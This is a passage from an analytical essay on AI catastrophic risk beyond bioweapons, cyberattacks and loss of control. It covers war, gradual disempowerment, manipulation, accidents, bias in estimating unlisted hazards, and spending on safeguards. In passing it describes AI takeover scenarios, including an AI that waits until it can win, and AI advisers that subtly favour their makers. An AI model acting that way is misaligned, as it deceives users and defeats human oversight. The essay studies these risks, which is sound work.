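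Counting events instead of deaths gives a similar answer. Interpolating between Cirillo and Taleb's figures yields one conflict with more than a million deaths about every 36 years, or a 2.8% chance each year. Righetti's model implies that AI adds roughly 0.4 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic that large. To add as much risk through war, AI would need to make conflicts of that size about 15% more frequent.

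Nobody knows whether 15% is realistic. The historical rates cover two thousand years, and nuclear weapons may have made large wars rarer but much worse. Still, a 15% increase is modest compared with Righetti's sevenfold increase in the risk of an epidemic. War starts from a much higher base rate, so even a small proportional increase from AI would have a large effect.

The objection to counting war is that states could fight all of these wars without AI, which is why war has trouble passing OpenAI's "net new" test. That is a good reason to count only the risk that AI adds, but not to exclude war altogether. If a false alarm from an AI warning system started a war, the first-step rule would put all the war's deaths in the remainder, even those from biological weapons or cyberattacks.

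### Slow loss of human influence

A third route to disaster does not require a plot or an attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and, less obviously, because these systems have always needed human work to run.

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Companies need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens.

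Competition would push in the same direction. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make them easier to replace. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and each one might do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making individual systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

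Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy. If total output grew by 10% a year and people's income by 2%, then after 50 years people would be 2.7 times as rich but would receive about 2% of what they could have had by keeping their original share. This loss wouldn't show up in their living standards. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

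Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic damage and rights violations gradually weaken society until one crisis sets off a collapse. Jedlička objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people have often resisted new technologies or changed how others used them.

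This criticism is a serious one, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect companies that gain from replacing people to spend part of their profits on influencing governments and public opinion, which would help them grow further. Strikes and votes work while a country still needs its people, so resistance would be most effective early on, when the harm was small and easy to dismiss.

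Jedlička does not think that resistance would make the transition safe either. He expects serious social conflict and argues that some of the worst disruption could come from people's expectations about AI, before the most advanced systems exist. He compares this with a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If he is right, the resistance that is usually offered as reassurance would replace a slow danger with one that could be sudden and violent.

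It is very hard to estimate how likely these outcomes are, because no modern economy has run without human labour. Whether relative disempowerment counts as a catastrophe also depends on values, since it could happen without anyone dying or becoming poorer. Absolute disempowerment would be a catastrophe by any definition, but it would happen only if almost every attempt at redistribution failed.

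How much this hazard adds to the risk outside the three domains depends on its classification. Chin treats it as a gradual form of loss of control that involves many AI systems and no single defining event. On that view, it supports the claim that the three domains make up most of the catastrophic risk, as the slow handover did in an earlier hypothetical example.

### Manipulation and the loss of shared facts

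AI can produce false stories cheaply and tailor them to individuals. Bales reports that by early 2025 text written by language models was about as persuasive as text written by people, although disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results. Models have improved since, so his findings are weak evidence of what they can do now.

AI may pose greater dangers than open propaganda. 80,000 Hours describes people relying more and more on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, and campaigns that target individual members of Congress with arguments, money and AI help for their re-election. Even without deliberate deception, events might move so fast that only those with the best AI could follow them.

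The worst outcome of manipulation would be a society that could no longer agree that an emergency exists or act on it. In the earlier epidemic example, an outbreak that began with ten people died out because quarantine cut the reproduction number from 2 to 0.9. If manipulation made people distrust official warnings, and this halved the effect of quarantine, the reproduction number would be 1.45. The outbreak would then grow into an epidemic, with about 17,000 new cases in the twentieth round alone.

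In this case, manipulation is a risk factor, and the deaths belong to the biological domain. Manipulation could similarly help someone seize power or push a government towards war. The case for counting manipulation alone as a catastrophe is weak. 80,000 Hours thinks that interference with people's understanding probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration of power by itself, though it says this is the least studied of the routes it considers. Someone who treats the collapse of democracy as a catastrophe could still count a collapse caused mainly by manipulation, but there is no clear example of AI manipulation causing a stable democracy to collapse.

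### Accidents in infrastructure, finance and medicine

AI causes harm by accident quite often. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses the AI Incident Database, which had collected more than 1,200 incidents and near misses since November 2020, including 279 added in 2025 when she wrote. Hoffmann identifies three ways AI does unintentional harm: the system makes an error, its supervisors fail to catch a problem, or the system does damage because of where someone has used it.

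Harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable the AI is, and many cases involve simple, single-purpose systems. Tests of the most advanced models would therefore miss many accidents. But the database relies on journalists, who pay more attention to dramatic incidents, and we can't infer how large the worst accident could be from a count of small ones.

AI makes accidents worse only if it causes more harm than the people or machines it replaces. Bales suggests that it could do so even if it made fewer mistakes, because one mistake might affect many places at once. For example, 1,000 hospitals might run their own systems, each with a 1% chance a year of a failure that kills ten people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, scattered across the country. If all the hospitals adopted the same AI system, with a 0.2% chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the expected toll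 would fall to 20 deaths a year. But a failure would kill 10,000 people, so the hospitals would have a catastrophic risk that they didn't have before.

Ten thousand deaths would exceed METR's threshold of thousands of deaths, but a million would require a failure a hundred times as large. Accidents are also easier to repair than attacks, because attackers can look for a new weakness after engineers fix the old one. The most dangerous cyber scenario, in which attackers strike again after each recovery, therefore doesn't apply to accidents.

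Finance can much more easily produce a catastrophe measured in money than one measured in deaths. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so a crash that cut it by only 0.1% for a year would cost more than $100 billion. If many trading systems used similar models, they might all sell at once. It would be hard to decide how much of the loss AI caused, since markets crashed before AI existed.

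In medicine, AI could cause large harm that is hard to notice. A system that raised the yearly death rate of 100 million patients by one death per 10,000 would kill 10,000 people a year. No single death would stand out, and the total might never count under a law that covers only single incidents. But if someone looked for the harm, doctors could compare patients treated with and without the system, then fix the system and stop the harm.

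### How survivable harms combine

Assessing these hazards separately may understate their combined risk, even if each might be manageable alone. FAS uses a standard formula from security studies, in which risk equals threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence. AI may affect all three. If it raises each by 30%, risk rises by about 120%, because 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.2. Studying each factor separately and adding the increases would give only 90%.

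In Bales's polycrisis argument, the effect could be larger because one harm can weaken the institutions that deal with the others. He assumes that the world starts without a superintelligent AI or a single dominant actor, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues its goals without limit. Even so, he sees three ways in which interacting harms could end in an existential catastrophe. Power could become extremely concentrated, people could hand most decisions to competing AI systems, or a weakened society could be easier for AI to take over. He adds that such a society might be less able to survive a pandemic or avoid a nuclear war.

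Adding up the risk from each harm separately understates the total. In an invented example, five harms, such as mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks, each have an independent 20% chance of hitting a country badly in a given decade. One harm alone leads to a catastrophe one time in 1,000, two together do so one time in 100, and three or more do so one time in ten.

| Harms in the same decade | Chance | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Contribution to the total |
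|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 41% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Two | 20% | 1% | 0.20% |
| Three or more | 5.8% | 10% | 0.58% |
| Total | | | 0.82% |

An analyst who studied each harm alone would find a 0.02% chance of catastrophe from each and add the five up to 0.1%. The actual chance is eight times as high, mostly because of the few decades in which three or more harms coincide. If the harms had a common cause, such as a sudden improvement in AI, all five might occur together in a fifth of decades and not at all in the rest. The chance of catastrophe would then be 2%.

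The example also undermines the idea that each group of harms has a share of the total. Suppose two of the five harms are cyberattacks and biological attacks, and the other three lie outside the three domains. Preventing the cyberattacks and biological attacks would cut the total from 0.82% to 0.21%, a fall of 74%. Preventing the other three instead would cut it to 0.07%, a fall of 91%. The two reductions add up to 165%, so neither is a share in the ordinary sense. Supporters of the concentration claim could correctly cite the 74%, and opponents could correctly cite the 91%.

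All of this depends on how sharply the danger grows with the number of harms. If two harms were only twice as dangerous as one, and three only three times, the total would be 0.1%, the same as in the separate analysis. Bales gives reasons to expect harms to weaken institutions but doesn't measure the effect. Interactions between harms can also reduce the risk. If early accidents led to rules that halved the chance of every harm, the total in the example would fall by about three-quarters, to 0.19%. Some hazards also partly rule each other out. 80,000 Hours notes that if one country held all the power, the risk of war between great powers would disappear.

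### Which of these could rival the three domains

Defenders of the concentration claim can reply that these hazards do most of their damage through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. This reply works well for manipulation, whose clearest route to mass death is making another danger worse. It works for the slow loss of influence only if loss of control is defined to include it. It works partly for a polycrisis, since Bales's list of harms includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also unemployment and concentration of wealth. It mostly fails for a seizure of power, because the AI systems may be under firm human control, and for nuclear war, because nuclear weapons would cause the deaths.

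Another reply is that society has time to correct slow harms. This is convincing for medical errors and many infrastructure accidents, as long as people monitor the systems and keep a fallback. It is less convincing for the loss of human influence, because people would also be losing the means to correct it. It hardly applies to coups, nuclear war or a market crash, which could be over in days or hours.

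Defenders can also point to the lack of evidence that these hazards would reach a catastrophic scale. This objection is fair for manipulation, medical accidents and gradual disempowerment. War has killed tens of millions of people, so the only doubt there is how much AI adds to the risk. The same objection applies to loss of control, which also has no precedent at a catastrophic scale.

The next table gives the threshold at which each hazard could rival at least one of the three domains.

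| Hazard | Threshold at which it could be a rival | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in infrastructure and finance | Dozens of deaths, or $100 billion | Many organisations rely on the same or similar AI systems |
| War between major powers | One million deaths and above | AI makes very large wars about 15% more frequent |
| Seizure of power | Lasting damage to institutions | A small group gains control of far better AI than anyone else has |
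| Slow loss of human influence | Lasting damage to institutions, or extinction in its absolute form | Resistance comes too late, and the author doesn't count it as loss of control |
| Manipulation | Probably none on its own | It would have to destroy a stable democracy without help from another hazard |

When catastrophe is defined by a number of deaths, war is the strongest rival to the three domains, but it outranks biological and cyber attacks rather than loss of control. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's takeover scenario a 0.2% probability, which implies about 340,000 expected deaths a year if a takeover killed everyone. AI would have to more than triple the frequency of wars with over 50 million deaths to add that many. If only one takeover in ten killed everyone, the frequency would need to rise by only about a quarter.

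If lasting damage to institutions counts as catastrophic, a seizure of power is the strongest candidate for a large risk outside the three domains. Davidson estimates that AI adds eight percentage points to the probability of one over 30 years, which is comparable to the higher estimates for a takeover by AI itself. Someone who counts only deaths could accept that estimate and still give a seizure of power a small share of the catastrophic risk.

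## Unlisted hazards and the estimate of the remainder

The remainder includes coups, wars and the other named hazards, along with hazards that nobody has thought of. Anyone who thinks the remainder is small must believe that the unknown hazards are small too. People usually express this belief by giving "other" a low number in a list of risks. Psychologists have studied such estimates since the 1970s and found that people tend to set them too low.

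### The car that fails to start

Engineers analyse failures with fault trees, which begin with an unwanted event and branch into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew one for a car that fails to start and tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

In the study described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), participants imagined 100 trips on which the car would not start and estimated how many of the failures came from each branch. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups of students saw trees with only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". The instructions told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

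Students with the full tree attributed 39% of the failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "other", but they put 14% there and gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average.

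| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share that "other" should have had | Part of the missing share that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

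Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which seems a little harsh. On the same tree, the mechanics moved more than twice as much of the missing share as the students did, but still less than half of it. The groups of mechanics were also small.

In a second study, people who saw the shorter trees also thought the car was less likely to fail. A short list of AI hazards might likewise lower both people's estimate of the total risk and the share they give to "other".

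The correct answers in the table come from people who saw the full tree, and nobody knows whether they were right about cars. The experiment therefore shows that estimates depend on the list, but not which list gives the most accurate estimates. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two, so a longer list can distort estimates too.

### Why "other" gets too little

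The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation. People judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can lead to different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for one possibility and s(B) is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is:

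s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking a description into its parts usually increases its support, because each part brings its own evidence to mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks a combined support of 60 and gives "everything else" 15. That person would then assign 20% of the risk to the remainder. If the same person reads the names of four hazards outside the three domains and gives each a support of 10, the remainder's share rises to 40%, although the person has learned nothing new about the world except, perhaps, which hazards to consider.

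Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, so it would help to ask experts how many of 100 AI catastrophes would come from each source. That probably wouldn't solve the problem, because the students and mechanics were already estimating how many failures out of 100 came from each cause.

People underestimate the "other" branch of a fault tree mainly because the missing causes don't come to mind, according to Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). People might also assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes, which would make it reasonable to leave little for "other". Russo and Kolzow tested this by varying how credible the story behind the tree was. People did have clear expectations of a credible tree, but these explained none of the underestimate. Ambiguity about which branch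 a cause belonged to increased the underestimate, and it is often unclear which category an AI hazard belongs to.

### What this means for surveys with a fixed list

Suppose that experts who saw every known hazard would assign 65% of the risk to the three domains, 30% to named hazards outside them and 5% to hazards that nobody has named. If a survey offers them only the three domains and "everything else", their own estimates imply 35% for "everything else". If they move the same fraction of the missing share into that category as the mechanics did, they will report about 17%. If they do no better than the first group of students with missing branches, they will report about 10%. A low figure for "everything else" in such a survey is therefore weak evidence for the concentration claim.

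A long list can lead a survey to overstate the remainder. Support theory suggests that merging some of the 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues would probably have raised the ceiling of about 23% on the three domains' share. But the experts rated each listed risk separately, so a hazard missing from the list added nothing to the total. The survey therefore probably overstates the listed part of the remainder and omits the unlisted part.

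Researchers could measure the effect by randomly giving half of a panel a short list of hazards and the other half a long one. If one half put the remainder at 10% and the other at 50%, neither figure would deserve much trust. Similar figures from both halves would be much better evidence than either survey alone.

### How sound the reasoning is

Even a careful argument for a small remainder may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is the probability of an event if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

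P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report might put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the overall chance is about one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues applied this to particle colliders. One analysis put the chance that an American collider would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 0.01% chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was wrong. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers found a gap in the safety case. The case had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been left to observe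 anything else. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower. The physicist Lisa Randall made a similar point in another context. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes her remark that a prediction of low risk is "meaningless" if the underlying assumptions are much more uncertain.

The formula works for the remainder too. Suppose that someone's reasoning puts the remainder at 1% of the total risk and is 90% likely to be sound, and that the remainder is 30% if the reasoning is unsound. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, and about three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong. The result depends on both guesses:

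| Chance that the reasoning is sound | Remainder is 10% if unsound | Remainder is 30% if unsound | Remainder is 60% if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| 70% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 15.5% | 30.5% |

These figures assume that the total risk is the same in every case. If the reasoning is wrong because it missed hazards, the total would be larger. Suppose the three domains carry 99 units of risk either way. A 30% remainder is then about 42 units, and the combined estimate of the remainder rises from 3.9% to 4.9%.

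A defender of the concentration claim can accept all of this, since a remainder of 4% or 5% is still small. With the 30% guess, the remainder would reach 20% only if the reasoning were about twice as likely to be unsound as sound. Ord and colleagues say their argument matters most for tiny probabilities, where allowing for a flaw can multiply the estimate a thousandfold. Here it multiplies the estimate by four or five. The argument also applies to high estimates, so someone who is sure that the remainder is 95% should lower that figure.

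The main question is whether 90% is a reasonable level of confidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as papers in leading journals, and they treat this as a lower limit on the share with serious flaws. Unlike those papers, an estimate of the AI remainder rests on judgement rather than data, and experts have a poor record of judging how confident they should be. Slovic and colleagues describe seven leading geotechnical engineers who predicted the height at which an embankment would fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 128.

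Physicists have also been wrong because they left something out. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Since people who understood the theory and knew how much was at stake made this mistake, a 10% chance of error looks low for a claim about technologies that don't exist yet.

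A second, independent argument would lower the estimate. If each argument had a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that both were unsound would be 1%, and the combined estimate in the example would fall from 3.9% to 1.3%. But independent arguments are hard to find in this field, because companies have borrowed from each other's lists and many of the same people write the papers and answer the surveys.

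### Toby Ord's residual categories

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years and gave a separate figure for unnamed hazards. He counts extinction, a collapse without recovery and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses most of his figures. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) give his figures for engineered pandemics and total risk in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

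| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

Unforeseen and other human-made risks together come to 5.3%, about a third of Ord's 16.7% total. His figures add up to more than that total, partly because he rounded them and partly because more than one of the catastrophes could happen in the same century. He considers unforeseen risks as large as engineered pandemics and more than 30 times as large as nuclear war or climate change, which he puts at 1 in 1,000 each. Raising the threshold usually concentrates risk in fewer hazards, but even at this extreme threshold Ord assigned a large share of the risk to hazards he couldn't name.

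Ord's figures are not estimates of AI risk, so the third can't serve as an estimate of the remainder. "Other" covers nanotechnology, dystopias, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments, most of which need not involve AI. Only the unforeseen category, a fifth of the total, covers unnamed hazards, which might come from AI or from unrelated technologies. It is also unclear whether "unaligned AI" includes misuse of AI or a slow handover of power to machines. Ord focuses on an AI system that seizes control but mentions both as further threats.

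Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for unforeseen risks. The post about his estimates calls even that margin surprisingly narrow. It is also hard to see what could change his mind about a category that contains no identified risks. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed what had changed since the book in climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He could report developments in all four, but unforeseen risks by definition have no known developments to review.

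### Whether an unnamed hazard can have a number

Nobody can test a figure for hazards that have not been described, and a different author could have written 1 in 300 with as much justification. Critics can therefore call such figures meaningless, and there is good reason to distrust precise shares that include them. But leaving the hazards out treats their risk as zero, which is almost certainly wrong. It is more honest to give a range. An author could report the three domains' share with the unnamed part at 1%, 10% and 30% of the total and see whether the conclusion changes. If the three domains made up 80% of the risk from named hazards, their share of the total would be 79%, 72% and 56%. They would keep their majority in every case, but the rest of the risk would not be negligible in any of them.

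### Whether a warning would come first

A hazard that nobody has named today may get a name long before it can kill a million people. If small events come first, people will add it to the list and act. The chance of such a warning depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get deadlier. If each tenfold rise in deaths makes an event ten times rarer, the first event with at least 10,000 deaths has a 1% chance of killing a million or more. If events become only about three times rarer, the chance is 10%. So a smaller event would usually come first as a warning, unless the hazard has no small version. An AI system that waits to act until it can win would have no small version, and the same could be true of an unnamed hazard.

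People also have to recognise the warning. The pesticide DDT was in widespread use before scientists considered its side effects, and the damage that acid rain did to ecosystems was slow to come to light. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry's use of probabilistic risk assessment dates from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and NASA recognised the method's importance after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In both cases engineers already had the method but adopted it seriously only after a disaster. Genetics researchers, by contrast, raised the possible dangers of recombinant DNA before any harm had occurred. According to Slovic and colleagues, they soon regretted it, because people in the public debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. That reaction might make other scientists slower to speak up.

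### How far systematic analysis can shrink the unlisted part

Assessors can look for unnamed hazards instead of guessing at them. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, criticise the usual practice of assessing only commonly cited hazards. In their method, assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the opportunities its situation gives it and the parts of society it could affect, and ask at each point what could go wrong. They then trace how the harm could spread, place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their assumptions.

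This is the best of the three replies, because it turns part of the unnamed risk into hazards that people can study. It probably also finds hazards too dull for anyone to write an essay about. But risk analysts have overestimated their own thoroughness before. The American government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was a very expensive attempt to calculate the chance of a reactor meltdown, and in 1978 a review committee concluded it was "certain" that the study had understated its margins of error. Many surprises are also combinations of familiar things. One fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. An analyst could have listed each failure without noticing that one event could cause them all.

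The risk from unlisted hazards is harder to estimate for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues note that engineers can break a power grid into parts with known failure rates, but nobody can do this with a modern AI model, which may also fail in ways its designers never considered. They say that no current method can guarantee safety.

A method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake can also estimate how many hazards a search has missed. Suppose two teams independently list 20 hazards each, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably finds about half of all hazards, which implies about 40 in total. The teams named 30 between them, so about ten are missing. If both teams had started from the same published lists, however, 18 of their hazards might match, and the same calculation would suggest that almost nothing was missing. Hazards that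 are hard for anyone to imagine would make the estimate too low even if the teams were independent. The method also doesn't measure how large the hazards are, and a single missing one could be larger than all the rest.

Wisakanto and colleagues therefore want assessors to leave an "ample buffer" for what they can't foresee. The fault-tree experiments give a rough idea of how large that buffer should be when the list of hazards is short. The mechanics would have had to double their figure for "other" to match colleagues who saw the whole tree, and the students would have had to roughly triple theirs. A remainder of 2% would still be small after doubling or tripling, but a remainder of 15% would become 30% or 45%.

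## From shares of risk to the value of targeted safeguards

Even a good estimate of the three domains' share of the risk, with a buffer for unnamed hazards, is not enough to decide where to spend money. That decision also depends on how much risk targeted safeguards remove, how much broader measures would remove, and what each costs.

### The basic comparison

Suppose the three domains account for a share S of all catastrophic risk, and targeted safeguards remove a fraction t of that share. The safeguards then remove S × t of the total. General resilience measures, such as backup systems and emergency capacity, reduce harm whatever the hazard. Suppose they remove a fraction g of all risk. The better use of money is whichever removes more risk per dollar, so at equal cost targeted safeguards are better if S × t is larger than g.

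The next table assumes that targeted safeguards halve the risk in the three domains. A supporter of the concentration claim might put S at 0.8. The lower value, 0.23, is the most that the Delphi survey of 272 experts supports if risk means the expected number of catastrophes.

| Share of the three domains (S) | Total risk that targeted safeguards remove (t = 0.5) | Reduction that general resilience must achieve at the same cost | Reduction it must achieve at half the cost |
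|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.23 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.75% |

Halving the risk is a plausible assumption. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts' average estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the three closest risks were about 45% lower in total with pragmatic mitigations, though the experts were not judging targeted safeguards alone.

The gain rises in proportion to S, so someone unsure which of the two values is right can average the results. If they think the values are equally likely, they should expect targeted safeguards to remove about 26% of the risk.

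Because S and t multiply, t matters as much as S. If the three domains hold 80% of the risk but safeguards remove only 15% of it, the gain is 12%, almost the same as in the table's second row. People who disagree completely about the concentration claim can therefore still agree on the value of the safeguards.

A single value of t can also hide large differences between domains. Suppose biological weapons account for 30% of the total risk, cyberattacks 10% and loss of control 40%. Experts in the biorisk study by Williams and colleagues expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the biological risk that AI adds. If that estimate holds, and other safeguards halve cyber risk and cut loss-of-control risk by a tenth, the reductions are 27%, 5% and 4% of the total risk. Three-quarters of the benefit then comes from biological safeguards, although loss of control is the largest risk.

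Some targeted safeguards might achieve so much because many attacks may share a bottleneck. The step-by-step models of Murray and colleagues can reveal such bottlenecks. Halving the chance of one step halves the chance of the whole attack. But attackers may get around the bottleneck. If DNA screening stops 90% of the dangerous orders that reach participating companies, and 30% of attackers can buy elsewhere, screening stops only 63% of attacks.

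### Diminishing returns and shifting shares

According to Saeri and colleagues, managers following the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 should divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. If the three domains account for 80% of the risk, they would get 80% of the budget. This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't account for the first safeguards usually achieving more than later ones.

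In the following invented example, total risk starts at 100 units. Every $1 billion spent on the three domains halves the risk left in them, and the same is true of the remainder.

| Spent on the three domains | Risk left in the three domains | Remainder | Three domains' share of the risk that is left | Removed by the next $1 billion on the three domains | Removed by $1 billion on the remainder |
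|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| $1 billion | 40 | 20 | 67% | 20 | 10 |
| $2 billion | 20 | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| $3 billion | 10 | 20 | 33% | 5 | 10 |

A planner with $2 billion should spend all of it on the three domains. A planner with more should split the rest equally between the three domains and the remainder, so one with $10 billion should spend $6 billion on the domains and $4 billion on the remainder. Dividing the money in proportion to the original risk would give the remainder too much at $2 billion and too little at $10 billion.

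The example may overstate the value of spending on the remaining risks. Safeguards can't target hazards that nobody has identified, so some of that money would have to go to general resilience, which may achieve less per dollar.

After $2 billion of spending, targeted safeguards have removed 75% of the risk in the three domains. The other risks are as large as before, but their share of the total has grown from 20% to 50%. In general, if the three domains start with a share S of the total risk and safeguards remove a fraction t of the risk in them, their new share is S(1 − t) ÷ (1 − S × t). A claim that they hold most of the risk can therefore be true today and become false because people acted on it. If their starting share is 80%, they stop holding most of the risk once safeguards remove three-quarters of the risk in them, and if it is 60%, removing a third is enough.

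A falling share is no reason to remove the safeguards, since the risk would return without them. But because the share can fall, anyone who quotes it should give its date and explain which safeguards the estimate assumes. An estimate that leaves out existing safeguards helps in deciding whether to keep them, while one that includes them helps in deciding what to add.

### What experts expect mitigations to achieve

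There is little direct evidence on t or g. The closest is a survey of expert opinion, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). In it, 76 experts rated how well 27 possible measures by developers of large AI models would work against four risks: disruption of critical sectors (including by cyberattack), damage to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. Two of these risks lie outside the three domains, and loss of control is not among the four.

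Uuk and colleagues picked out eight measures that experts rated highly against all four risks and often included in their preferred combinations of ten. The percentages are the share of experts who agreed that a measure would effectively reduce a risk.

| Measure | Agreement for the risk where it was lowest | Agreement for the risk where it was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
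| Assessing risks before release | 70% | 86% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Outside review of how a company tests for dangerous abilities | 63% | 83% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62% | 87% |
| Risk committees and internal audit teams | 59% | 79% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

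All eight can apply to many kinds of danger. Some narrower measures, such as "unlearning", scored lower. Unlearning tries to remove a specific ability, such as pathogen design, from a model, and 8% of the experts thought it wasn't yet feasible. So the experts thought a safeguard could be useful in a domain without focusing on it.

But agreement that a measure works doesn't show how much risk it removes. If every expert thought that incident reporting would remove 1% of the risk, agreement would be 100% and g would be 0.01. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too optimistic. They also did not compare the measures' costs.

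Only a quarter of the people Uuk and colleagues approached took part in their survey, and 8% of those who did worked in industry. Participants answered in 2024, before AI agents broke into real companies. The survey covered only steps for AI developers, so it doesn't show how these compare with DNA screening or backup power for hospitals.

The experts' comments suggest that even broad measures work unevenly. Several compared incident reporting to aviation's systems and wanted it to include near misses, though one warned that too many reports could overwhelm reviewers. Experts considered safety drills useful for sudden emergencies but less so for slow harms such as bias or damage to democracy, and some thought audits might miss risks that build up gradually. A measure that covers the remaining risks in principle may therefore do much less against the slow ones than against a cyberattack.

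### Where attention goes now

With diminishing returns, a dollar achieves more where others have spent little. No public breakdown of spending by domain seems to exist, so the best evidence is indirect. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks in the Delphi survey.

Among the 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination by AI as a risk and 35% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks. Only 4% acknowledged dangerous capabilities and 2% misalignment. None mentioned the concentration of power or the race between developers, although the Delphi panel had rated both among the five most severe risks. Across all the risks, there was no clear relationship between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it.

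If acknowledgement reflects effort, loss of control is far more neglected than cyberattacks, and the risks outside the three domains include both popular and neglected ones. A list of only those three domains would hide these differences. An extra dollar might do more against misalignment or the concentration of power than against cyberattacks, even if all three risks were equally dangerous.

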